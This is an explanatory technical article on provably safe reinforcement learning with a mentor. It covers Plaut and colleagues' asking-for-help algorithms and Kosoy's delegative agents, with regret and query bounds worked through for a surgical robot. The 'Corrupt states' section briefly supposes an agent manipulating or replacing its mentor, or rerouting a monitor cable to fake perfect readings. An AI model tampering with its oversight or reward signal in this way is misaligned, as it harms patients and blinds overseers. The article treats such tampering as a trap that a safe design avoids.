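| 1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The regret here is a difference of logarithms, so a regret of 0.01 means that the agent is at least 99% as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe, and a regret of 0.52 means that it is at least about 60% as likely. In ten dimensions, the robot asks for help on 72% of its time steps and can still be only about 60% as likely as the surgeon to avoid catastrophe. It would need a run of 10⁴² steps to reach a regret of 0.01 and a query rate of 10% in ten dimensions.

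This happens because an agent needs far more examples to cover a space with more dimensions. To have an example within about 0.1 of every point, it needs about ten on a line but on the order of ten billion in ten dimensions. The algorithm compensates by accepting more distant examples, which makes each mistake more serious.

The factors that the table leaves out make the bounds worse. In one dimension, they raise the regret from 0.01 to the 0.14 calculated above, mostly because of the logarithm. In ten dimensions, if each number ranges from 0 to 1, opposite corners of the space are about 3.2 apart, and Dⁿ can reach 100,000. The bound on queries is then far larger than the number of time steps, so it doesn't limit how often the agent asks for help.

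### Trading questions against risk

A designer who wants a safer robot can reduce the distance threshold r. In this algorithm, a smaller r also means more random queries, because ε controls both. For a million steps in one dimension, again without constants and logarithms, the choices are:

| Distance threshold r | Random queries | Queries from the distance test | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
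| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 320,000 | 100,000 | 0.0001 |

Each tenfold reduction in r cuts the regret by a factor of 100, because the robot makes a tenth as many mistakes and each adds a tenth as much regret. The reduction also makes the robot ask about three to four times as often. At r = 0.000001, the robot would ask on every step.

In the 2026 journal version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues improve on these numbers. They show that any learner that works well without catastrophic risk can replace Hedge, as long as it does not need the mentor's answer before predicting. They also use the fact that the class contains the mentor's own policy, which predicts every answer correctly, so the number of mistakes grows with 1/p instead of 1/p². With r at 0.0001 and 100,000 random queries, this lowers the regret from 0.01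 to about 0.001. Their own settings lead to fewer questions but higher regret, with about 32,000 queries and a regret of 0.03 in one dimension. Both still grow with dimension, reaching 530,000 queries and a regret of 0.53 in ten dimensions.

A much simpler method also does well when situations can be placed along a line. An appendix to the paper on avoiding catastrophe describes this method, which underlies the result that a robot can follow a threshold rule even against an adversary. The algorithm divides the line into buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket that comes up, and reuses the answer there. After a bucket has been used for a set number of steps, the algorithm splits it in half and asks once in each half.

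With a million steps, we can start with 20,000 buckets, each 0.00005 wide, and split a bucket after 50 uses. Mistakes can happen only in the bucket that contains the surgeon's threshold. That bucket allows at most 50 mistakes, each costing at most 0.00005 × L. After a split, only one of the halves contains the threshold, and mistakes there cost at most half as much. The total loss is therefore at most

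50 × 0.00005 × L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.005 × L,

with about 60,000 queries at most. These figures include all the constants. Unlike the Hedge-based algorithm, though, this one needs direct access to the number that describes the situation, so it cannot work from distances alone.

### What the agent never sees

In both algorithms, the robot never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour depends only on the situations, the surgeon's answers and its own random draws.

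A single run therefore satisfies the bound for every admissible payoff function at once. A hospital could score the same operations by the risk of fatal bleeding or by the risk of a severed nerve. It could even wait until the run was over and choose the measure that made the robot look worst. The number of mistakes would be the same, and each would still lower the payoff by at most L × r, as long as the measure satisfied local generalization with the surgeon's policy and the same L. Plaut and colleagues need this simultaneous bound when they extend the guarantee from safety to reward.

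The disadvantage is that the robot cannot learn from a near miss. If a wrong pause made the patient visibly worse but did not kill them, the algorithm would not use that evidence. Plaut and colleagues suggest future work on learning from bad but survivable experiences, particularly for agents without a mentor.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee only compares the robot with the surgeon, so it offers little assurance if the surgeon is unsafe. The January 2025 version of the paper by Plaut and colleagues uses the difference between their chances of avoiding catastrophe, while the August 2025 version uses the difference between the logarithms of those chances, which is stricter. The stricter comparison requires the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step to be at least a fixed limit, μ₀. In both versions, the mentor is a fixed policy that always gives the same answer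 in the same situation.

The algorithm must also know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. If the surgeon's real policy is not in the class, the limit of 1,400 mistakes no longer applies, and although each mistake still does little harm, a million of them together can be fatal. A broader class makes this failure less likely but makes the list of candidate policies longer, and the algorithm has to work through the whole list whenever it updates or uses the weights. The list of 410,000 policies for thresholds is manageable, but with the same ε, the list for a class of VC dimension 10 could contain up to about 10⁵⁶. Plaut and colleagues hope to adapt existing methods that avoid going through the whole list.

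They also note that, with a standard technique, the agent doesn't need to know T in advance. It runs the algorithm for a short stretch, then restarts it for a stretch twice as long, and so on. The query rate still goes to zero, but the regret bounds for the early stretches add up to a fixed amount, so plain restarts don't prove that the total risk goes to zero.

The distance measure is the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because the limit on the risk from each mistake depends on it. If the robot wrongly treats an unfamiliar situation as familiar even once, that step can carry any level of risk, and the proof doesn't account for this. The algorithm runs without L, but a designer needs L to work out how strong the guarantee is. In the million-step example, the total added risk is at most 0.14 if L is 1. If L is 10, the limit is 1.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't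 exceed 1.

The nearest practical equivalent is out-of-distribution detection, which covers methods for recognising inputs unlike those a system has learned from. Plaut and colleagues call it an open question whether the standard methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. In the journal paper, they compare their assumption to having a perfect detector, which nobody has built.

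## Proofs that a cautious agent can also earn high reward

If holding still is safe, a surgical robot that never operates avoids catastrophe without asking the surgeon for help, but no patient gets an operation. Plaut and colleagues ended their 2025 paper on avoiding catastrophe with an open problem about agents that must also earn reward. The problem is whether an agent can keep both its regret and its number of queries sublinear in T when it gets a single attempt, some of its actions are irreversible, and late rewards count as much as early ones.

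In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Plaut and colleagues study an agent that never observes reward and behaves exactly as it would if safety were its only goal. Their new contribution is a proof that this agent still earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. The proof consists of three reductions, each showing that a method for solving one problem can also be used to solve a harder one.

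### States with no way back

The environment in the proof is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state must therefore include everything about the patient and the instruments that affects what happens next.

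In a communicating process, the agent can always find its way back from a mistake. A multichain process is the general case, where there may be regions the agent can never leave once it enters, or never re-enter once it leaves. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the example of a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. They argue that essentially any real system with irreversible decisions is multichain.

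Yu and Heidt also show how to learn the best long-run policy in a multichain process without a mentor. Their algorithms require a list, in advance, of the states each action can lead to. They may also need data from several runs, because a single run may miss regions that matter. A robot that learns on real patients gets only one run, and nobody can list all the states it might encounter.

Regret is again the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, each from its own run of T steps with the same starting state:

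E[Σ r(s′ₜ, m(s′ₜ))] − E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here r is the reward, m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, s′ₜ is the mentor's state on step t of its own run, and sₜ and aₜ are the agent's state and action on step t. The safety model has only the agent's run, and it compares the agent's action on each step with what the mentor would have done in the same state. The proof therefore has to connect this comparison with the one between the two runs.

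### First reduction: from every answer to a random sample

The chain of reductions starts from standard online learning, in which a learner sees the right answer after every prediction and loses one point for each wrong prediction. The first reduction lets an agent with a mentor ask for answers at random instead of seeing all of them. The agent queries with probability k/T on each step, which gives k queries on average over T steps, and shows the learner only the steps on which it queried.

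The theorem states that if the original learner has regret of at most R(T) over T steps, the new one has regret of at most

(T/k) × R(k).

R must be concave, meaning that its growth rate never increases with T. The number of random queries varies from run to run, and concavity ensures that this variation cannot increase the average regret.

Suppose the surgeon pauses the operation whenever the bleeding monitor reads above a threshold, which could be any of 1,024 readings. If the surgeon gives an answer on every step, Littlestone's algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, however long the run. Now suppose the robot queries the surgeon at random about 31,600 times in a million steps, or once every 31.6 steps on average. The algorithm learns only from the queried steps, so it makes at most ten mistakes on them. The robot commits to each prediction before it sees the answer, so it is equally likely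 to query whether the prediction is right or wrong. The expected number of mistakes over the full run is therefore at most 31.6 times ten, or 316.

The robot's actions between queries still change the patient, however, so the shortened run looks to the learner like a game against an opponent who reacts to its moves. Plaut and colleagues show that this imagined opponent obeys the same smoothness limit as the real environment, so the learner's original bound still applies.

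The result depends heavily on how few mistakes the learner makes. Standard regret bounds grow roughly with the square root of T, which would allow about 5,600 mistakes in this example. Plaut and colleagues note that such bounds are too weak for the last reduction. They can use better ones because the policy class contains the mentor's own policy, which makes no mistakes. The learner then makes at most d mistakes for a class of Littlestone dimension d, and at most on the order of d log T + 1/σ for a class of VC dimension d with smoothed inputs.

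When one candidate policy is perfect, the learner can also reduce a policy's weight more for each error. In the version of the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, one wrong prediction on a random query cuts a policy's weight to about 37% of its previous value, relative to policies that were right. With the settings of the 2025 paper, the same cut would take well over a hundred wrong predictions.

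### Second reduction: from few mistakes to cheap ones

The robot would still be useless if any one of the 316 mistakes could kill the patient. The second reduction adds the distance test, and the threshold here is ε. A wrong action that passes the test is therefore at most L × ε riskier than the surgeon's.

The distance test must not invalidate the learner's guarantee. When the test triggers a question, the robot takes the surgeon's action, which may differ from the one the learner proposed. The robot therefore keeps a separate record for the learner, which lists the learner's proposals as the actions taken and only the random queries as queries. The learner then behaves as it would without the distance test, so any learner with a suitable bound can be used.

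The theorem covers any learner that makes at most k random queries and R mistakes on average. Added up over the whole run, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's is at most

L × ε × R,

and the number of queries is, up to a constant factor, at most

k + R + A × Dⁿ / εⁿ.

A is the number of actions, and n and Dⁿ have the same meaning as in the earlier bounds. The last term counts the questions needed to cover the state space with examples.

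In the example, let L be 1 and ε be 0.001. The total extra risk is at most 0.001 × 316 = 0.316. The distance test adds at most 316 queries after wrong proposals and about 1,000 after right ones, so the robot makes about 33,000 queries in a million steps.

For the general result, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The total extra risk is then of order

L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

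which goes to zero as T grows. For adversarial inputs, the term 1/σ drops out. This total is a sum of extra risks, where the safety guarantee usually concerns a product of chances. Plaut and colleagues suggest reading the sum as the total amount of irreversible damage. They use it in the last reduction because, unlike the logarithm of the product, it still makes sense when an action is certain to cause a catastrophe.

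### Third reduction: from safety to reward

The third reduction leaves the algorithm as it is. Suppose an agent's total extra risk is at most R for every environment and every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret in any multichain process is then at most

(T + 1) × R,

provided that the rewards and the transitions of the process satisfy local generalization too. If R goes to zero as T grows, this bound is sublinear.

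The example of the robot that never moves does not contradict this result, because that robot is safe by only one measure. The theorem requires a bound for every admissible payoff function, and a payoff can be the probability of anything, such as the tumour being out in the next state. If the robot holds still when the surgeon would make the final cut, it does badly by this measure, so it does not satisfy the theorem's condition. Plaut and colleagues also stress that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not in general lead to high reward there.

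Their algorithm satisfies the condition because, as with the safety guarantee, a single run meets the bound for every admissible payoff function at once.

### Worse states and worse actions

The proof splits regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. State-based regret is the mentor's reward in its own run minus this quantity, and it measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's. Action-based regret is this quantity minus the agent's actual reward, and it measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches.

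In a ten-step example, the surgeon earns 1 point per step while the patient is stable. After an organ is damaged, even the surgeon can earn only 0.4 per step. The robot copies the surgeon except on the third step, when it makes a bad cut that earns 0.8 and damages an organ.

| | Steps 1–2 | Step 3 | Steps 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in their own run | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Surgeon's actions in the robot's states | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
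| Robot in its own run | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The regret of 4.4 has a state-based part, 10 − 5.8 = 4.2, and an action-based part, 5.8 − 5.6 = 0.2. Over a million steps, the same cut would reduce the reward by about 600,000 points through worse states, but the action-based part would still be 0.2, so scoring only the robot's actions would miss almost all of the loss.

The action-based part is easy to limit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake can lower the reward on its own step by at most one point. In the monitor example, 316 mistakes can lower the total reward by at most 316 points in this way.

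For the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues limit how far the two runs can drift apart, without trying to work out which of the agent's states are worse. The gap between the runs on a given step is the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the chance that the surgeon's run is in the set and the chance that the robot's run is.

The gap starts at zero because both runs begin in the same way. If the robot followed the surgeon's policy exactly, the gap could never grow, because applying the same policy in the same environment cannot make two runs easier to tell apart. The gap grows only when the robot acts differently, and by no more than the different action changes the probabilities of the next state.

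The safety bound limits the sum of these changes. The payoff at each step can be the probability that the next state falls in any set of states chosen for that step. This payoff satisfies local generalization if the transitions do. The surgeon's total payoff over the run therefore exceeds the robot's by at most R. This holds for every choice of sets, so the gap between the runs never exceeds R.

A gap of R lowers the expected reward on any one step by at most R, so over T steps the state-based regret is at most T × R. In the monitor example, R is 0.316, so the robot loses at most about 316,000 points through worse states. It loses at most about 316 more through worse actions. If the surgeon would earn 900,000 points, the robot earns at least about 583,000 on average.

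The limit on the gap is also a safety guarantee. For example, it applies to the set of all states in which the patient is dead, so on every step, the chance that the robot's patient is dead is at most R higher than the chance that the surgeon's patient is dead.

Asking the mentor a little more than three times as often lowers the bound on regret by a factor of about 31. With 100,000 random queries and a distance threshold of 0.0001, the robot makes at most 100 mistakes on average, R falls to 0.01, and the regret is at most about 10,100. The total number of queries rises from about 33,000 to about 110,000.

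A second version of the theorem drops local generalization for rewards. If R₁ limits the number of mistakes and R₂ the total extra risk, the regret is at most

R₁ + T × R₂.

This matters because rewards often change abruptly. A robot might earn a point for finishing a suture and nothing for pausing, however close the reading is to the surgeon's threshold. Counting mistakes works even with such abrupt changes, and the first two reductions already provide the count.

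### The final bounds

Put together, the three reductions give an expected regret in multichain processes of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

and an expected number of queries of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

These formulas are for two actions. Both contain the same power of T, so for a million steps, without the other factors, the regret and the number of queries are equal:

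| Numbers describing a state (n) | Power of T | Queries | Regret | Each as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 530,000 | 53% |

With one number per state, both shares would fall to 1% after 100 million steps, which would take the robot about 13 years at 21,600 decisions a day. With ten numbers per state, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

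The remaining factors weaken the regret bound further. If d, L and σ are all 1, the term in brackets is about 15 for a million steps, which raises the regret bound in one dimension from 32,000 to about 470,000. In ten dimensions the bound rises to about eight million, which is uninformative because an agent can lose at most a million points in a million steps.

Traps do not seem to cause these slow rates. Plaut and colleagues point out that in 2012 Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same power of T for environments where the agent can recover from every error. That bound allows infinitely many states and uses an assumption much like local generalization. A mentor thus allows an agent to learn at the same rate when some errors are irreversible. However, this approach takes up the mentor's time, and it compares the agent with a reference policy that is only as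 good as the mentor.

### A stronger assumption about similarity

The extension from safety to reward makes local generalization more demanding. For safety alone, borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby state may change the risk of catastrophe only slightly. For reward, it may change the whole distribution of next states only slightly:

‖P(x, m(x)) − P(x, m(x′))‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

P(x, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state x. The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. It ranges from 0 to 1.

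Suppose the surgeon keeps cutting at a reading of 0.549 and pauses at 0.551. If L is 1, pausing instead of cutting at 0.549 may change the probability of any set of next states by at most 0.002. But a pause leaves the tissue intact and a cut does not, so the next states differ even if both choices are equally safe. If each action has only one possible outcome and the two outcomes differ at all, the total variation distance is 1, and L would have to be at least 500. Readings closer together on either side of the threshold would need an even larger L.

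A better encoding can make the assumption hold, as it did for spots on an X-ray, but again only by building more of the mentor's policy into the distances. The theorem is most informative when each action's outcome is partly random and the mentor switches actions at points where the choice has little effect on what happens next.

The transition function now produces the states, so smoothness also becomes a condition on the environment. No action may concentrate the next state on too small a part of the space. The version for finite Littlestone dimension works without this condition, but does not cover a surgeon whose threshold could lie anywhere on a continuous scale.

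### Help in the form of rollouts

An earlier algorithm needs far less help, though of a different kind. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let a learner specify a policy and request a rollout, a sample of what happens when someone follows it. Over T steps in a large class of multichain processes, their algorithm has regret of order √T, by a measure they call active regret, and requests on the order of log T rollout transitions. Ignoring constants, a million steps would mean 1,000 points of regret and about 14 transitions. The algorithm also did better than two standard exploration methods, R-Max and UCRL, in small grid worlds.

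These numbers hold only when the number of states is finite. An agent can then eventually get help with every state. Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of states. For the surgical robot, the number of states has no useful limit, because a camera image of an operation almost never repeats exactly.

The bound also depends on γ*, a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, this makes both the regret and the number of rollouts proportional to T in the worst case. Their own bounds apply however bad the irreversible actions are, as long as local generalization holds.

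The two methods also require different things of the helper. A surgeon can demonstrate the next move, which also benefits the patient. To show what the robot's own policy would do, someone must carry it out on the patient or run it in a simulator good enough to replace the patient. Rollouts are an easy source of help when such a simulator exists, but otherwise demonstrations may be the only kind available.

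### Limits that remain, and work in 2026

Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that the agent starts with no data and learns only from its own queries, so its queries must cover the entire state space. They expect that data recorded before the run could improve the bounds significantly. A hospital with thousands of filmed operations would have such data, but the current proof does not use it.

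The proofs also require full observability, so the agent must see the whole state on every step, including whatever the mentor responds to. If the surgeon paused because of a change in the tissue that the robot's camera could not detect, the robot would record two different answers for what looked like the same state. No policy in its class would then fit the surgeon's behaviour, and the limit on mistakes would no longer hold.

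The algorithm also still needs the equivalent of a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Plaut observes in *generalization and caution agenda* that researchers have studied such detection widely in settings like image classification but less in agents, where the greatest safety risks arise. The agenda treats detection as a separate research question from how to choose a cautious response, such as asking for help or taking a safe fallback action. Liaw and Plaut studied agents that have no mentor but can decline to take a risky action.

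Research on *safe exploration*, or learning without serious accidents, has also produced a regret bound that relies on a fallback policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that is given a conservative policy and switches to it during real runs whenever safety requires. Between switches, the agent explores to improve its world-model, an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. It then trains in a simulation built from that model, where each attempt ends as soon as the agent would need the conservative policy. Ending the attempt cuts off further reward, so the agent learns to avoid such situations when it can safely earn more another way.

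SOOPER can therefore improve on the conservative policy it starts with. The agent of Plaut and colleagues ignores rewards and is guaranteed only to come close to its mentor, so a robot that learns from a surgeon also picks up the surgeon's bad habits. By contrast, Kosoy's earlier result for finitely many states shows that an agent with a mentor can approach the best possible reward if the mentor never acts unsafely and has some chance of taking the best action.

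## Proofs for agents that delegate when a listed hypothesis warns of a trap

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the mentor's. The agent can approach that standard because it observes rewards, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses about the world, one of which must be true. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and calls a query a delegation because the mentor always acts in the agent's place.

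### From a rational mentor to a sane one

The approach began with Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where only the mentor knows the reward. The agent has to infer what is good from the mentor's actions, so the mentor must choose the best action more often than any other.

In the comments below the post, Kosoy gives an example with three actions, where one earns a point, one earns nothing, and one leads into a trap. If the agent plans over t steps, the mentor has to prefer the best action to the one that earns nothing by a margin somewhat larger than t^(−1/3), which is about 0.2% for 100 million steps. Detecting a preference this small takes roughly 1/0.002², or 250,000, observations. The agent in the proof delegates a similar number of times, on the order of t^(2/3), or about 215,000.

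One reader asked whether a mentor who chooses partly at random might sometimes fall into the trap. Kosoy replied that the mentor must become more careful as t grows. In the example, the chance of the fatal action has to be smaller than about *e* to the power of −t^(2/3). For 100 million steps, that is about *e* to the power of −215,000, so in practice the mentor would never take the fatal action.

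A few months later, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent observe the reward as well, so the mentor no longer has to reveal which action is best. The mentor only has to be sane, which means that in every state they never take an action that leads into a trap, and they take an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. If ε is 1%, the mentor can spend nearly all their time on useless actions, provided these are harmless. This weaker assumption gives a weaker bound, with regret of order t^(3/4) instead of t^(2/3). Over 100 million steps, that is a million points of regret instead of 215,000, ignoring constant factors.

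The 2019 paper keeps the sane mentor and shows how the bounds depend on the number of hypotheses.

### The algorithm, step by step

Each hypothesis combines a world-model with a policy for the mentor. The mentor's policy must be sane in the world that the hypothesis describes. The agent knows the reward for each state, and starts with equal belief in all N hypotheses. It then proceeds as follows:

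1. At the start of each stretch of time, it draws one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. On each step, it looks up the action this policy prescribes. If the mentor would never take that action in the present state under some surviving hypothesis, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
3. It updates its beliefs on the next state and, if it delegated, on the mentor's action.
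4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the stretch it takes only actions that the mentor might take under every surviving hypothesis. If there is no such action, it delegates.

A sane mentor never enters a trap, so any action they might take under the true hypothesis is safe. The agent therefore cannot enter a trap while the true hypothesis survives. It treats the mentor's avoidance of an action as a warning, even if the action is harmless, and doesn't calculate how dangerous the action is.

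### Three drugs, one of them fatal

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is unstable and the robot can give drug A, B or C on each time step. One drug works, one is useless and one is fatal. The patient is stable on the next step 90% of the time after the drug that works, and 30% of the time after the useless one. Each step on which the patient is stable earns one point. The surgeon gives the working drug 60% of the time, the useless one 40% of the time, and the fatal one never. The robot has three hypotheses:

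| Hypothesis | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Useless | Fatal |
| 2 | Useless | Works | Fatal |
| 3 | Fatal | Useless | Works |

Hypothesis 1 is true. With stretches of two steps and a threshold of 5%, a run might go like this:

| Step | Hypothesis followed | Planned drug | Result | Belief in 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | C | Robot delegates, surgeon gives A, patient stable | 82%, 18%, 0% |
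| 2 | None (3 discarded) | None | Robot gives B, patient stable | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 3 | 2 | B | Robot gives B, patient unstable | 91%, 9%, 0% |
| 4 | 2 | B | Robot gives B, patient unstable | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 1 | A | Robot gives A, and continues to do so | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The robot's first plan would have killed the patient. It delegated because the surgeon never gives C under hypotheses 1 and 2. The surgeon's choice of A then ruled out hypothesis 3, under which A is fatal. On step 2, the surgeon might give either A or B under both remaining hypotheses, so the robot was free to choose. It gave B, and a lucky recovery misleadingly raised the probability of hypothesis 2. Two failures then reduced that probability to about 1%, so the robot discarded the hypothesis. The robot delegated once and learned the rest from its own results, though it gave some useless doses in the process.

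### Why the agent can stop asking

An agent that never discarded a hypothesis could delegate forever because of a one-in-a-billion suspicion. A reader of the first post asked why consulting the mentor isn't always better if there is always some chance of a disastrous action. Kosoy answered that rewards are bounded, so even a trap causes only a finite loss, and the agent can accept a risk that goes to zero as its horizon grows.

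The agent could discard the true hypothesis. Averaged over which hypothesis is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most η × (N − 1), or 10% in the drug example. A lower threshold reduces this risk but makes the agent delegate more often.

Kosoy limits the number of delegations by measuring how much the agent learns from each. When the agent delegates instead of taking its planned action, the mentor has at least an ε chance of taking that action under the hypothesis the agent is following, and no chance under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η. Observing the mentor therefore gives the agent a minimum amount of information, of order η × ε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln(N), so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

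ln(N) / (η × ε).

With the constant from the proof, this allows about 160 delegations in the drug example as long as the true hypothesis survives, though the run above needed only one.

### The bounds in numbers

Kosoy gives later rewards less weight. A reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the agent's horizon. The designer sets the threshold in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the length of a stretch in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Regret, as a share of the largest possible reward, is then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Without the other factors, this gives:

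| Horizon in steps | Steps per stretch | Threshold η | Delegations | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

For the surgical robot, 100 delegations in 10⁸ steps would be one every six or seven weeks on average. But the other factors are large. The full bound on regret is

C × (N⁶ × ln(N) × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

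where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a recoverable error can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. The bound on delegations is a probability. The chance of more than K delegations is at most the regret bound plus a second term divided by K, and this term also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2).

With C set to 1 and the other values from the drug example (ε = 0.5, A = 3, τ = 0.9), longer lists have this effect at a horizon of 10⁸:

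| Hypotheses (N) | Regret bound | Delegation term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 1,900 |
| 10 | 68% | 20,000 |
| 100 | Above 100% | 1.1 million |

With three hypotheses, the chance of more than 19,000 delegations is therefore at most about 19%. With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is uninformative.

Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the regret bound, and the horizon must grow more than 64-fold to bring it back down. If the surgeon's threshold on the bleeding monitor could be any of 1,024 readings, each a separate hypothesis, the regret bound would stay above 100% until the horizon reached roughly 10²⁰ steps. Plaut and colleagues' bounds handle the same class easily because its Littlestone dimension is only 10, but they assume local generalization.

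Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over all hypotheses, then multiplies by N to get a guarantee for each. Kosoy expects other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

### Doing better than the mentor

The surgeon in the drug example keeps the patient stable on 66% of time steps (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Once the robot has identified the right drug, it does so on 90%. If the robot always delegated, it would stay at 66%, and its regret would never fall below 24% of the largest possible reward.

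A sane mentor can be far worse than this surgeon. Kosoy notes that if no action is dangerous, even a mentor who chooses at random is sane for a small enough ε. If the surgeon gave the working drug only slightly more than 1% of the time and the useless one otherwise, the patient would be stable on about 31% of steps under the surgeon, but the robot could still reach 90%. Lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.01 doubles the regret bound and raises the delegation term about tenfold.

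The robot improves on the surgeon by doing consistently what the surgeon does only occasionally, but it can't discover a treatment that the surgeon would never try. The definition of a sane mentor rules out cases where only such a treatment is optimal, because it requires the mentor to have some chance of taking an optimal action in every state.

### Corrupt states

Some states are dangerous because the agent can no longer trust what it learns there. In the first 2017 post, Kosoy calls the mentor corrupt if someone has manipulated the mentor, replaced the mentor, or sabotaged the channel that carries the mentor's answers. In the second post, a corrupt state also makes the reward signal unreliable. A robot that rerouted the cable from the blood pressure monitor could keep receiving perfect readings indefinitely, even if the patient died.

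Kosoy treats corruption as a trap. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state that the agent can't leave and that earns nothing. The mentor has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but must never take an action there that might lead to corruption. There must also be a near-optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. If, under some hypothesis the robot hasn't ruled out, the surgeon would never reroute the cable, the robot delegates before rerouting it. The robot therefore doesn't have to recognise corruption from within a corrupt state, where its evidence would be worthless.

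The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that the same protection covers harmful changes an agent might make to itself. It adds that Kosoy left the results on corruption out of the 2019 paper for lack of space.

The definition in the first post was looser than it appeared, requiring only that the agent could avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the value. A reader showed that being hit in the face with a brick before the third round formally counts as avoidable, even if it is certain to happen, because the harm is brief. The definition therefore restricts only events that cause lasting loss.

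### What "reachable" assumes

One step in the proof about corrupt states assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting point, and drops any state it can't reach. Commenting on Kosoy's second post, the forum user michaelcohen objected that "You could just be left with one state after that!" and suggested that the result covers only ergodic environments, where the agent can always return to a state it has left.

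The objection is mistaken because the proof drops only states the agent can't reach, not states it can't return from. In Kosoy's two-state example of a trap, the agent can reach the trap from the start but can't get back, so the proof keeps both states. Dropping a state the agent can't reach changes nothing, because the agent would never have visited it.

The same reader questioned the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes, and Kosoy corrected the claim in the 2019 paper.

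### A mentor who never enters a trap

The assumption about the mentor is harder to defend. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that it was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". For example, if an epidemic were spreading and every day of delay risked permanent loss, a sane mentor would already have to know how to stop it, so there would be little need for the agent.

Kosoy's later work on catastrophe mitigation allows the world to start in a dangerous state, where the mentor's actions carry some risk of catastrophe at every step. It requires the mentor to avoid traps reliably only after the danger has passed. MIRI reports that in this setting the agent can avert catastrophes that the mentor could not avert alone.

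The mentor may also be mistaken about the world. Kosoy shows in the first post that if the mentor acts sensibly on their beliefs, and the agent regards those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does as well as possible as judged by those beliefs. Kosoy considers this the best one can expect. But if the surgeon wrongly believes that a drug is safe, the robot may give it too.

A surgeon who is safe when operating alone may not be safe when taking over halfway through a procedure that the robot planned. Kosoy has suggested that the mentor keep a written diary of their reasoning, and that the agent be required to continue it whenever it acts. A surgeon who took over could then read what the robot was trying to do. Kosoy's proofs do not model the diary.

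### Discounting, computation and the list of hypotheses

In an early version of *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) object that Kosoy's bound depends on the discount factor and doesn't show what happens to regret as time passes. With a horizon of 10⁸ steps, a death after a billion steps would reduce the total value by less than 0.005%, so the regret bound alone would permit it. But the proof also contains a stronger safety guarantee. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η × (N − 1) over the entire infinite run, and the agent can't enter a trap unless it makes that error.

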